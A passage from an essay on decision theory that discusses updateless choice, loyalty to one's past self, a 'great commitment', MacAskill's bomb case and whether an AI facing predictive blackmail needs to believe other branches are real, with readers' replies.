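An open-minded agent that refuses to pay is hard to describe as loyal to its past self, which planned to pay and had never heard of No-mega. The agent is following a plan that its past self would have made if it had thought of No-mega, but no past self that had thought of No-mega ever existed.

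### A commitment made on the spot

The 2026 essay that explained updateless choices as cooperation with one's past self gives loyalty a much larger role. Its author asks readers to make a "great commitment" immediately, by resolving always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The author says everyone should do this because it is good by definition. On this view, decision theory can still be used to determine which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

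For a follower of CDT, the commitment comes too late to affect predictions that someone has already made. The author thinks this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting us closely enough to tell whether we would make this commitment.

The author then rewrites MacAskill's bomb case with a milder alternative. If you don't take the box with the bomb, you set off a harmless shower of glitter and spend a few hours cleaning your living room. In the story, a person who has made the great commitment is horrified to see the bomb. She works out that her earlier self would have accepted a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. She lunges for the glitter but finds that she can't betray herself, so she takes the box with the bomb and burns to death.

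The author describes the woman's motive as a new sense of acting correctly, something like loyalty to one's past self. Unlike Beth, the woman isn't thinking of the trillions of other selves who don't have to clean. This seems to be a third kind of reason for updateless choice, apart from strategy and concern for other branches.

How far it does so depends on what stops her from taking the glitter. If she is unable to take it, she has bound herself, and DiGiovanni would say that she had no decision left to make. If she could take it but would hate herself afterwards, as the story also says, she is acting on what she now wants, like the person who wants her life to make a good story. If she could take it and feel only relief, the essay offers no further reason for her to burn.

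In the author's everyday example, telling yourself in the evening to get up early makes you do it even if you don't feel like it in the morning. This binding is modest and sometimes fails. The author concedes that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the great commitment with her life at stake.

### Whether the other branches have to be real

The same writer thought this account had limits, and argued in a later essay that defenders of functional decision theory were hiding their most important assumption. A blackmailer who threatens only those he predicts will pay might threaten an AI as soon as it is switched on, before it has had time to commit itself to anything. The AI would have been better off as the kind of agent that refuses, but once it has received the threat, refusing will only make things worse for it.

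The writer thinks the AI has no reason to refuse unless it holds some unusual view about reality. It might believe that other branches exist and that its choice matters there, or that refusing makes its own situation impossible, much as Soares says of the traveller who doesn't pay. Or it might suspect that it exists only inside someone's reasoning about what it would do. The writer is sympathetic to such views, and complains only that people who argue about the theory rarely mention them.

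Beth could say she cares about other branches without believing they are real. The writer calls this a formal trick, because nobody cares about something without feeling on a gut level that it is real. The example of Machina's mother casts some doubt on that. It matters to her that Benjamin would have had the treat if the coin had landed the other way, but she doesn't imagine that he is eating it somewhere. However, she cares about this for the sake of an actual child, whereas Beth wants to benefit a self whose existence is in doubt.

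Dai replied that his first post on UDT had been quite explicit about its metaphysics. He thought being updateless about coins fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, but that nobody knows what view of reality would fit being updateless about logic. His exchange with DiGiovanni partly supports the writer's diagnosis. Dai takes seriously the idea that every mathematical structure exists. DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, sees why someone might find a mathematical universe attractive but is largely unconvinced.

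Other readers thought no metaphysics was needed. One said that an action can be good just because it belongs to the most successful strategy, whatever else exists. The writer asked in what sense refusing is the most successful strategy for an AI that is already facing blackmail and will be worse off if it refuses. The reader answered that the AI compares strategies in a model of the world and doesn't have to believe that every possibility in the model is real. This is Anna's position, and it leaves open why the AI should use a model that includes possibilities it has ruled out.

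Another reader gave the example of a poker player facing an alien she will never meet again. The best overall strategy is to roll dice and sometimes fold, even where, the reader said, raising would win her more. The reader argued that if the roll calls for a fold, any game theorist would tell her to fold, and nobody would accuse him of believing in other worlds. The writer replied that the game theorist would be wrong, because he would be applying habits from repeated games to a game she will play only once.

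The dice example can be explained without that reply. When a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose randomly between two moves, both have the same expected value against the opponent's strategy. If raising were worth more, she would always raise. So obeying the dice costs her nothing, while paying Omega costs $100. The card game in which Alice hides her low cards from Bob is a fairer comparison, because the best policy there costs her money when her card is low.
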